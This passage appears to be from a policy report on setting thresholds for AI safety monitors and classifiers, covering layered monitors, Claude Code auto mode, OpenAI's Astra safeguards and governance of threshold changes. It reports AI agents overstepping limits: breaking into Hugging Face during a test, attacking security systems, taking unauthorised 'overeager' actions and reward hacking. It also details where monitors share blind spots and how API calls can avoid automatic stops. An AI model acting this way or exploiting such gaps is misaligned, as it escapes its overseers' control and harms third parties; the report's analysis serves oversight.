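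### Why fewer fallbacks cannot show that safety held

Dangerous requests are so rare that they barely affect the number of fallbacks. Suppose a classifier flags 100,000 biology requests in a month, 10 of them dangerous, and an update cuts the total to 15,000. The total falls by 85% whether the updated classifier catches all 10 dangerous requests or only 2.

Fallbacks can become less frequent because the classifier discriminates better, its threshold is higher or its definition of danger is narrower. Users can also lower the fallback rate without the monitor improving. Biologists tired of interruptions may take their work to another company, and others may learn to avoid words that trigger the classifier.

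To separate these explanations, Anthropic would need to run the old and new classifiers on the same labelled requests and publish how many harmful ones each missed. The requests should be labelled under both the old and new rules, because a request that the new rules permit would otherwise not count as a miss. The July and August announcements don't include this comparison. The September system card compares several models' safeguards on test sets, but it doesn't estimate how many harmful requests got past them in real use before and after the change.

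That estimate would require a large audit of unflagged traffic. The company has suitable data because it keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. It deletes nearly all of this data afterwards, so it would have to audit the old classifier's traffic within those 30 days or set aside a labelled sample that its privacy rules allow it to keep.

A company might also worry that publishing miss rates would help attackers. A breakdown by technique could, because it would show them the weakest defence. A single rate for a large, undisclosed test set would reveal much less, and Anthropic has already published a detection figure for one specific technique, the 99% in July. Anthropic could also share the full results with outside testers in confidence. Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the July change, and Anthropic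 reported that the researchers considered both versions extraordinarily strong.

Even if the classifiers' miss rate stays the same, the right threshold can change with the model, because the model may refuse harmful requests that the classifiers miss. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations about biological weapons, Fable 5.1 without its extra safeguards behaved appropriately somewhat less often than Mythos 5 had, although the usual instructions in the Claude app and the production safeguards reduced the problem, according to the system card. If a new model is more willing to answer harmful requests, each one the classifier misses is more likely to lead to harm, and a threshold that suited the previous version may be too high.

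## Monitors that stop or report an agent's own actions

Misuse classifiers assess what a user is trying to get from a model, whereas misalignment monitors look for unauthorised actions the model takes on its own initiative, such as deleting a shared database or using a password it came across. In these cases the user is usually the one who needs protection, so the operator can sometimes ask them whether a flag is correct.

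### A thousand alerts from tens of millions of runs

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on five months of monitoring the coding agents its employees use. A language model read each trajectory, the full record of what an agent saw, reasoned and did. Across tens of millions of trajectories, it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest severity.

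The monitor raised one moderate alert for every 20,000 trajectories if there were 20 million in total, or one for every 90,000 if there were 90 million. Either way, it raised about seven alerts a day, few enough for staff to read them all.

The alert rate doesn't show how often the agents misbehaved, because very different rates of misbehaviour can produce the same number of alerts. Suppose there were 1,000 alerts from 20 million trajectories, and 600 of the alerts came from tests. If the other 400 were all genuine and the monitor missed nothing, one trajectory in 50,000 contained misbehaviour. If only 100 were genuine and the monitor caught 1% of such cases, one trajectory in 2,000 did.

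Staff could learn more from the test alerts, because they can count the tests they ran. If 800 tests produced 600 alerts, the monitor detected 75% of the tests, though real misbehaviour may look different from the tests.

The absence of top-severity alerts is reassuring only if the monitor detects such cases. By the rule of three, if it detects 80% of them, there were probably fewer than four, but if it detects 1%, there could have been 300. Severity ratings also have their own cut-off, so a grave case that the monitor scores too low counts as moderate.

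The monitor had flagged everything that employees reported themselves, which was OpenAI's one independent check. This is weak evidence about subtle cases, because employees report only what they notice.

The monitor covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the gaps were mainly in unusual or local setups. With 20 million trajectories, about 20,000 would go unmonitored, or 20 for every alert.

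A larger gap was outside coding. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that, judging by later tests, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the problem was where the safeguards ran, and moving a threshold would not have helped. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, so its alert counts before and after that change cover different traffic.

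### From probes to people

The expanded system's first layer is a set of probes that read the model's activations at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower checks that use more compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers as activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response.

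Each layer has its own threshold. Suppose the example company, with its usual 10 dangerous actions a day, uses its loose setting as a cheap first layer. A second layer reads only what the first one flags, and passes on 95% of the dangerous actions and 2% of the harmless ones. A third layer reads only what the second one passes on, and flags 95% of the dangerous actions and 5% of the harmless ones.

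| Layer | Actions it reads | Dangerous actions passed on | Harmless actions passed on | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000,000 | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Second | about 10,009 | 8.6 | about 200 | 4% |
| Third | about 209 | 8.1 | about 10 | 45% |

With the layers, people would receive about 18 flags a day, nearly half of them real. With the strict threshold alone, they would receive 107, of which 7 are real. The layers catch more real cases with fewer flags because the later ones add information, so together they form a better monitor with a new ROC curve.

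Layering also saves compute. If the second layer uses 50 times as much compute per action as the first, and the third uses 1,000 times as much as the first, all three together use about 1.7 times as much as the first layer alone. Running the third layer on every action would use 1,000 times as much as the first layer alone. Raising the first threshold to the middle setting would cut the system's total compute by 37%, but would lower its detection rate from 81% to 72%.

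OpenAI estimates that monitoring an activity adds roughly 20% to its inference compute (the computing used to run a model), though this varies widely between workloads. The extra compute is needed even on days when the monitor flags nothing.

The arithmetic in the table holds only if the second layer's 2% and the third's 5% are false positive rates on harmless actions that the earlier layers have already flagged. Those actions are harder to classify than average because something about them looked dangerous. If the later layers react to the same misleading features as the first, they might pass on 20% and 50% of these harmless actions. People would then receive about 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 10, as many as at the middle setting with no layers.

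Shared misses have a different effect, which depends on how the layers combine. In this chain, every layer must agree before people see a flag, so the detection rate can't exceed the first layer's 90%. It falls to 81% if the layers miss actions independently, and stays closer to 90% if they miss the same ones. If any layer could raise a flag alone, shared misses would lower the detection rate. Two monitors that detect 90% and 95% of dangerous actions would together miss 0.5% if their errors were independent, but 5% if the better one missed only actions that the other also missed.

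Shared misses are a particular worry when a model monitors copies of itself. By March, OpenAI's internal monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the models it monitored. An OpenAI employee said the company ran several monitors, including older models, on each trajectory. This may reduce shared misses but won't necessarily eliminate them.

Monitors that read different evidence should overlap less in what they catch. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that activation probes caught cases of reward hacking (gaming a task instead of doing it) that monitors reading the model's written reasoning had missed. But a chain of monitors can lose this advantage, because if the layer after the probe reads only the text, it may well dismiss a flag for something that doesn't appear there. An operator could avoid this by sending the strongest probe flags directly to a deeper investigation.

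OpenAI looks for misses by auditing its current internal traffic, reportedly including a random sample of unflagged activity, and by testing the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Of these, only the random sample can reveal kinds of misbehaviour nobody had thought to simulate, but it would need to be very large to find rare ones, as the earlier audit figures showed.

### Half of Uber's alerts were false

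*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-layer system that Uber had run for over ten months, covering more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. A language model screens each session and sends any that is not clearly harmless to a second model, which investigates with access to company policies, known methods of attack and the source code of the agent's tools.

ADR's first layer screens tasks and is meant to escalate any doubtful ones to a second layer. On a benchmark of 42 malicious and 260 harmless tasks, ADR caught 28 of the attacks (67%) and raised no false alarms. When the researchers removed the first layer and sent every task to the second, ADR caught about 80% of the attacks, but it raised two false alarms and cost 29% more. The first layer had been discarding about one in six of the attacks that the second could recognise. Li and colleagues describe the escalation rule as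 the system's main control over its operating point, and say that no single setting suits every business.

The live results looked very different from the benchmark. Analysts at Uber labelled the alerts that reached them as follows:

- 34% were true, most often because an agent had exposed a password or other credential.
- 17% were true but not malicious, mainly because Uber's own security testers had set them off.
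- 49% were false, largely in long, complicated sessions such as the analysis of a big codebase.

A monitor can raise no false alarms on a benchmark and still have half its alerts turn out false in live use. If one session in 1,000 were dangerous and ADR caught 67% of the dangerous sessions, a false positive rate of 0.07% would make half its alerts false. At that rate, it would have an 84% chance of raising no false alarms in a test with 260 harmless tasks.

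ADR's precision is 51% if alerts triggered by security testers count as correct, and 34% if they don't. The higher figure is the better measure of the monitor, since it correctly flagged behaviour that would have been an attack from anyone else. The lower figure is more useful for planning reviewers' work. OpenAI's March count has the same ambiguity, because so many of its alerts came from tests. Uber could remove many of the 17% of alerts that came from testers by telling the monitor who they are, but someone who took over a tester's account would then attract less attention.

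Neither figure shows that ADR is more accurate than the example company's monitor, because exposed credentials are fairly common in Uber's traffic.

ADR collects its records once an hour, so it reports what agents have already done. A credential had often left the company by the time an alert appeared, and there were soon too many such alerts for staff to review. Uber therefore added a simple filter for text resembling a credential, which can block a prompt before it reaches the agent. Of its 212 detections, 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%. Li and colleagues note that such filters work for fixed patterns but fail where the danger depends on context.

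Under the expected-cost criterion, a catch is worth more when the monitor blocks an action than when it reports the action afterward. A late report lets staff replace a stolen password but can't undo what a thief did in the meantime. Blocking also makes a false alarm more harmful, because it interrupts someone's work. Uber could accept these interruptions because it limited blocking to a category in which false alarms were rare.

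### Error rates in Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve each command that might change something. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reads the same material and reasons before deciding.

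Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions, 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the company:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

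The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms but also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. A second stage can therefore help even when it reads the same material as the first, presumably because many of the false alarms occur when the first stage judges too quickly. But a more careful reading can't supply missing information. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Another stage with the same material might easily make the same mistake.

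With only 52 overeager actions, the 17% miss rate has a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Error rates can be much higher on deliberately ambiguous cases. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, in which auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of the others. The test was small and the account is second-hand, but the cases were harder and both error rates are worse than Anthropic's, so a different threshold can't explain the gap.

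The value of the second stage depends on how disruptive false blocks are. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second stage would remove about 780 false blocks for each extra dangerous action it missed. In auto mode, Claude receives the reason for a block and usually finds another way to continue, so a false block normally requires only one retry. If a retry takes ten seconds, avoiding 780 of them saves a little over two hours, and a deleted production database could easily do more damage than a delay of that length. If one action in 100,000 were dangerous, the second stage would save nine days of retries for each extra miss, which makes it look much better.

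After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, however, Claude Code asks the user to take over, or ends the process if it is running without an interface. False blocks would reach the limit of 20 after about 235 checked actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. An unattended agent on a very long job could therefore stop because of false alarms alone, and a limit that suits a one-hour session may be too strict for one that lasts several days.

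The number of sessions with a block is weak evidence about safety, because small error rates per action add up over a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier was useful. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce that figure if a typical session had about 26 checked actions.

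### People and the classifier on the same commands

Auto mode replaced human approval, so its miss rate matters mainly in comparison with people's. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the prompts they see. To find out how many dangerous commands they would stop, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and changed one prompt in each session to display a clearly dangerous command. It then gave the classifier the same commands:

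| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. The testers became less careful as prompts accumulated, blocking about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The project was not their own, and developers might protect their own code better. The study measured only detection, not how often people and the classifier block harmless commands.

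The table gives direct evidence that the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they caught only 6. Asking a person to approve everything the classifier allowed would therefore have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and would have restored all the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

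Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages depend on which sessions were flagged, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's percentage would be lower even if harm were equally common in both.

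Anthropic later improved the classifier itself in response to artificial attacks built by the AI safety company Apollo Research, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Anthropic did not report how false alarms changed in this test, so part of the gain could have come from blocking more actions overall.

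Users cannot authorize some actions in Anthropic's auto mode. It is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Such a rule makes sense when the harm is irreversible and the classifier's most common mistake is to classify actions as authorized when nobody authorized them.

### A pause in ChatGPT and a stop in the API

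In September 2026, OpenAI prepared to release Astra, the first model it rated as having a critical level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI monitored all external use of Astra with tools for misalignment, which it said required significant compute. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, it may ask the user to review the action before continuing. Elsewhere, such as in the API that developers use to build Astra into their own software, the task stops. OpenAI warned that false alarms would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

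A false alarm that delays a ChatGPT user by a minute could make an API customer lose an hour of work. Suppose the example company offers both services, each with the same traffic as before, and considers a miss as bad as 5,000 one-minute pauses. At that ratio, the middle setting has the lowest expected loss for the app. For the API, a miss is only as bad as about 83 one-hour stops, so the strict setting is best. A single threshold for both services would either interrupt API customers too often or miss too much in the app.

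This calculation assumes that users recognise the danger once the monitor has paused the task. If they rejected only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the extra dangerous action that the middle setting flags each day would justify only 680 pauses, but the setting adds 900 false alarms, so the strict setting would be best in the app as well. The detection rates would also overstate how many dangerous actions a pause prevents. At the strict setting, an automatic stop would prevent seven of the ten dangerous actions a day, but a pause would prevent only about one.

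Users will probably review a warning more carefully than a routine permission request if the warning is rare and says that a monitor has found something wrong. In Claude Code, users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they can be critical when the question seems worth their time. This advantage may not last if the threshold is low enough to make pauses routine. An operator could measure this by showing consenting users a few actions that are known to be dangerous and never run.

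A pause needs someone to respond. An API task may run overnight inside another company's software with nobody watching, and an unanswered pause then has the same effect as a stop. Developers could reduce the work lost by regularly saving the agent's progress, so that a stopped task can resume from its last safe point. If a false stop then set the task back a few minutes instead of an hour, that would justify a lower threshold without changing the monitor.

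### Higher-risk accounts and better-behaved models

For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests, and the monitors use more context to catch misuse. The broader refusals change the model's behaviour and what it may help with, and the extra context improves the monitor, so neither is simply a lower threshold. The reasoning is the same as for giving verified professionals looser settings, but here it supports stricter treatment because this group has a higher base rate of misuse.

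Deciding which accounts are higher risk requires another score with its own threshold and false alarms. A security researcher whose ordinary work resembles an attack is more likely than most users to be classed as higher risk. If earlier flags count towards the score, false alarms could put the researcher in the higher-risk group, and the stricter treatment there could produce more flags that appear to confirm the decision. An operator can prevent this by counting only flags that a reviewer has confirmed.

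A model's behaviour also affects the best threshold. OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original evaluation, while Astra never did. This suggests that Astra has a lower base rate of unauthorised actions, which would support a higher threshold. But Astra is also more capable, so each unauthorised action could do more harm. If such actions became a tenth as common and ten times as harmful, the best threshold would stay the same, but the precision of the monitor's flags would fall almost tenfold wherever real cases are rare.

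OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, so detection rates measured on Sol may be too high for Astra. The company aims for future models to be so well aligned that they never trigger these safeguards. Even then, harmless actions would set off some false alarms, and staff would need planted cases to check whether the monitor could still recognise a harmful action.

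## Who should be allowed to move a threshold

Moving a monitor's threshold can involve three decisions, and different people can make them. The first is how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, for example that one miss is as bad as 500 false alarms. The second is the operating point, the setting that suits this ratio, the base rate and the number of reviewers. The third is whether to change the setting in an emergency, when an attack is under way and there is no time for a meeting.

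Choosing a threshold requires a judgement about how much inconvenience some people should accept to protect others, and engineers have no special authority to make that judgement. The choice also depends on scores and audits that few people outside the developer can see. In an emergency, someone must be awake and have permission to move the threshold.

### Who pays for each error

A false alarm harms the user whose work it interrupts, and costs the developer money if that user leaves. A miss mostly harms outsiders, such as the owners of a hacked system. The main exception is when an agent damages its own user's files.

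A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore weigh misses against false alarms differently. Suppose the example company bears half the harm of each false alarm, through lost customers, but only a twentieth of the harm of each miss, through lawsuits and bad publicity. If a miss is really as bad as 500 false alarms, it is only as bad as 50 for the company. With the usual 10 dangerous actions a day, the strict setting, which flags least, is best both overall and for the company. If dangerous actions rise to 100 a day, the middle setting is best overall, but the strict one is still best for the company. Keeping the strict setting would then do more harm than the middle one, by an amount equal to 4,100 false alarms a day.

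Incentives can also lead a developer to flag too much. Anthropic learned from the export-control order of June 2026 that even a nearly harmless bypass could cost it weeks of sales. A developer may therefore go from flagging too little to flagging too much after a scandal.

Monitoring also costs money. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI was absorbing this cost while preparing to go public. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but said market pressure would partly determine how long it lasted.

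Legal liability could bring the two prices closer together. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If liability made the example company bear half the harm from a miss, its own price would match the true one. Liability works less well when victims can't trace the harm to a model, or when the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

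### The developer's safety staff

The people who run a monitor know the most about it. They can see scores drift, rerun stored cases and respond to a new method of attack on the day it appears. They also control the system directly, so they can act quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. A government office that had to request the data first could not act nearly as fast.

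Safety staff at the leading companies do not have final authority. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors pose anyway.

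The main objection to leaving thresholds with the developer is that the company can overrule its staff or rewrite the rules they apply. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this approach with one that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development. That may be correct, but Anthropic was deciding whether to release itself from its own commitment.

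Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, similarly argues that Anthropic put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns in a draft law it circulated in Congress. The draft law is weak evidence about how staff set a classifier's threshold, but it is better evidence against letting a developer alone decide how much a missed detection matters.

### Customers who deploy the model

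A customer often knows better than the developer how much harm an interruption does and what its agents have permission to do. A firm whose agents tidy its own test files bears the harm from both false alarms and missed detections, so it has a good claim to set the threshold for that work.

Customers who move a threshold can expose other people to harm as well as themselves, and a few customers are themselves attackers. A lower threshold mainly means more interruptions for the customer who asked for it, so a developer could allow that freely. The developer should allow a higher threshold only where any harm would fall only on the customer, which can be hard to establish. For example, a company's database may hold thousands of other people's records.

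OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, explains how customers can receive alerts about their agents. It describes no way for customers to set the threshold and no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped.

Customers may nevertheless have some control over what a flag does. In the Responses API, the monitor can stop a conversation automatically only when the customer's software preserves the context in certain ways. Other requests through that API can produce alerts but no automatic stop. The Chat Completions API has other safety checks but not this monitor. A customer annoyed by false stops might therefore avoid them by changing how its software calls the model, and restricting who can move the threshold achieves little if customers can do that.

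### Governments and independent evaluators

An elected government answers to the outsiders who bear most of the harm from misses, and it can bind every developer at once. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined other organisations in asking Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set mandatory safety standards (ARI, 2026). Anthropic offers some support for this in its own policy, where it writes that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments.

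A regulator could set a standard and let each developer choose any threshold that meets it. The standard could be a minimum detection rate on test cases that the regulator keeps secret, a limit on false positives, or the relative weight that developers must give to missed detections and false positives. The regulator could not sensibly fix the threshold itself, because scores are not comparable between monitors, or even between versions of the same monitor.

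Speed and information are the weak points of government control. The June order removed whole models from the market, although the dispute was about one technique for getting past a classifier. Public accountability also depends on people knowing what officials have asked for. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had to deal with a voluntary federal review whose details had not been published. A user blocked because of an unpublished standard can't tell whether to complain to the company or to the government.

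An independent evaluator could compare the old and new settings on the same cases without benefiting from either kind of error. Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers of its risk reports illustrate what independence requires. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, the individual reviewers must have no close personal ties to its staff, and the reviewer's income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

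Those reviewers publish comments but don't decide anything. Anthropic promises a full review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and contains significant redactions, although the trust can request one at other times. If evaluators had the final decision, they would be auditing a threshold they had set themselves. They would also have reason to demand too many flags if the public blamed them for misses but not for false alarms.

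Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor whom the developer chooses, pays and can replace has a reason to avoid findings the developer would dislike.

These strengths and weaknesses are a reason to divide the work. A public body is best placed to set the price or the minimum standard, safety staff to choose the operating point and handle emergencies, and an evaluator to check the results. Customers could choose their own settings where they would bear the harm themselves.

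### What company frameworks and US laws require

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the document in which the company explains how it complies with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The table compares its provisions on changing safeguards with Anthropic's and with related US laws and proposals:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Relevant requirement |
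|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Company commitment | Keep classifiers against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers; report noteworthy changes, usually in the next risk report |
| OpenAI's framework | Company commitment | Publish material updates to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days |
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework, comply with it, and justify material changes within 30 days |
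| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Adopt a framework for reducing serious risks |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Adopt a framework, report critical safety failures within 72 hours and have annual outside audits |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent audits, risk frameworks and incident reports |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Obtain government approval before releasing an advanced model |
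| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Accept evaluations and liability for some harm to third parties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Shut down a dangerous model when the Department of Homeland Security orders it |

OpenAI's framework does not set a threshold for a monitor or name the person who may move one, and neither do the sections of Anthropic's policy on safeguards, risk reports and governance.

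SB 53 could still limit threshold changes indirectly, because large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish (Mayer Brown, 2025). If a framework committed its developer to detecting 80% of dangerous actions, raising the threshold until the monitor detected 70% could break the law. The same change might be legal if the framework required only "appropriate" monitoring, so a developer can reduce its legal exposure by writing a vaguer framework. The law also doesn't define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), so it is unclear how large a change must be before the developer has to publish it.

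CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Announces New Security Safeguards After Internal Model Crosses “Critical” Threshold* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act proposes fines of up to $20 million a day for failing to shut down a rogue model. The power to force a shutdown might be valuable in a disaster, but it would not let officials ask for a slightly lower threshold. Under the federal bills on evaluation and licensing, a new regulator would write standards that could cover thresholds. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the requirements in the July version of the FRONTIER Act include independent audits and ongoing assessments. Auditors could use these to check whether a monitor still detects as much as its developer promised.

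Delays in reporting matter even when a company eventually reports every change. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If the example company followed the same schedule and moved from the middle setting to the strict one just after a report, during a surge to 100 dangerous actions a day, it would miss about 1,800 additional dangerous actions in the six months before the next report. If it had to report the change within 30 days, it would miss about 300 before the deadline.

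### Screening bodies and approved plans for change

The Dutch bowel cancer programme divided these decisions between public bodies. The Health Council advised on the balance of benefits and harms, and the public health institute, RIVM, moved the cut-off about six months after screening started. That would be far too slow a response to an attack on an AI system, but it is reasonable for a change in how benefits and harms are weighed.

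Public bodies have their own incentives, because long waiting lists embarrass a health service immediately, while a missed cancer may take years to appear. The missed cancers eventually showed up in the Dutch registry, but a public body responsible for AI monitors would have to rely on audits of unflagged traffic to find what the monitors missed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a faster arrangement for medical devices that use AI. Its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that manufacturers submit before changing a device. A plan mainly contains the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA authorises the plan as part of the original application (Ropes &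 Gray, 2024). The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*), but some other changes still require one.

A similar plan for the example company's monitor might contain the following:

- **Permitted change:** staff may switch between the strict and middle settings.
- **Reason for switching:** the seven-day estimate of dangerous actions has moved outside agreed limits.
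- **Test:** the middle setting must catch at least 225 of 300 planted dangerous actions before staff rely on it.
- **Expected effect:** the middle setting adds about 900 false alarms a day.
- **Changes outside the plan:** raising the threshold above the strict setting, retraining the monitor or redefining danger requires a new approval.

If the middle setting's true detection rate for the planted actions were 80%, it would pass this test about 99% of the time, but if the rate had fallen to 70%, it would pass only about 3% of the time. The company could therefore respond to a surge within a day while staying within limits that an outsider had examined.

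The FDA's arrangement works because the agency can refuse the first application. None of the state laws in the table gives a regulator that power over an AI monitor, though the MONITOR Act would create it for whole models. AI developers would also need to keep parts of their plans confidential, since offenders could use the planned settings to work out what would escape detection. Neither a developer nor a regulator can list every attack in advance, so staff would still need some freedom to act outside the plan.

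### Rules for routine changes

Advance triggers oblige staff to act when a stated condition occurs. They help because people agree on the condition before they know who will gain from ignoring it. OpenAI applied such a trigger to Astra, whose critical cybersecurity rating required stronger safeguards. OpenAI's governance framework also has staff record foreseeable conditions that might invalidate their reasons for accepting a model's risks. For a threshold, those conditions could include the statistical limits on confirmed catches discussed earlier.

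A trigger is weak if the company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or reached the framework's highest thresholds. Most of the document dated from 2023, so there was a good case for revision. A company could still make its triggers more credible by requiring board approval and a delay of perhaps 30 days before any change that weakens one.

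If a company separates sales from safety decisions, sales staff can report how false alarms affect customers but can't approve a higher threshold. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the safety policy, and employees can report violations to an executive outside that officer's chain of command. But the separation doesn't extend to the chief executive, who is responsible for both revenue and the final decision on risk. Safety staff also need a reason to care about false alarms, so a company could judge them on both error rates instead of rewarding them only for avoiding scandals.

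Two-person approval guards against mistakes and insiders who want to weaken the monitor. OpenAI uses multi-party approval and detailed logging to protect unreleased model weights. Thresholds deserve similar protection because raising one could disable much of a monitor. The second approver should examine the evidence independently and ideally come from another team. AI agents that the monitor covers should not be approvers or have access to the threshold setting.

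A useful log would record the old and new thresholds, who approved the change, the reason for it and its expected effect on both kinds of error. Staff should also store a labelled sample of cases so that an auditor can check what kind of change they made. For larger changes, they could add a short written argument that the new setting is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing a frontier training run, and the same idea would suit a decision to raise a threshold. But requiring a long document for every small adjustment would discourage staff from correcting bad settings.

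Appeals help individual users and can reveal a badly placed threshold. For appeals to work, users need to know why they were flagged, and the reviewer needs to be someone other than the person who set the threshold. OpenAI's alerts to API customers may not give a reason, which makes mistakes harder to contest. If users appealed 2% of the middle setting's 1,000 daily false alarms, and each appeal took 15 minutes to review, reviewers would need five hours a day.

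Appeals also produce one-sided evidence. A blocked user knows about the block, but someone harmed by a miss may never learn that a monitor could have prevented the harm. A company that moved its threshold in response to appeals alone would keep raising it. Evidence of misses has to come from audits of unflagged traffic.

### Emergencies and the return to normal

In an emergency, the person on duty should be able to lower the threshold or stop an agent without waiting for a second approval. According to CPO Magazine, OpenAI aims for an investigator to pick up a highly concerning flag within 30 minutes, and the investigator then has up to 30 minutes to clear it. The total delay could therefore reach an hour. Almost all of that would be time spent waiting for people, since Control Room needs only 35 seconds once someone decides. It would be safer to pause an agent before investigating if it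 could do irreversible damage within the hour.

Control Room also stops model output if the system itself fails. That is a sensible default for research jobs, because an unnecessary stop mostly hurts OpenAI. The same default could harm patients if a hospital depended on the model. An operator that might need to raise a threshold in such an emergency should require approval from two people and limit the change to the affected service.

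Emergency settings should have an expiry date. A lower threshold might lapse after 14 days unless someone other than the person who introduced it renewed it with fresh evidence. Without an expiry date, an emergency setting can stay in place because nobody discusses it. The Dutch programme still used its 2014 cut-off two years later, though it had other good reasons to keep it. A setting could expire while an attack is still under way, so the company should warn staff beforehand and not publish the date. Neither OpenAI's framework nor the governance section of Anthropic's policy includes expiry dates for emergency settings.

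Many of these rules make it easier to lower a threshold than to raise it. This protects outsiders, but it could lead to overblocking, in which a monitor keeps interrupting legitimate work long after the danger has passed. People would lower the threshold a little further after each new scare, and nobody would want to take responsibility for raising it.

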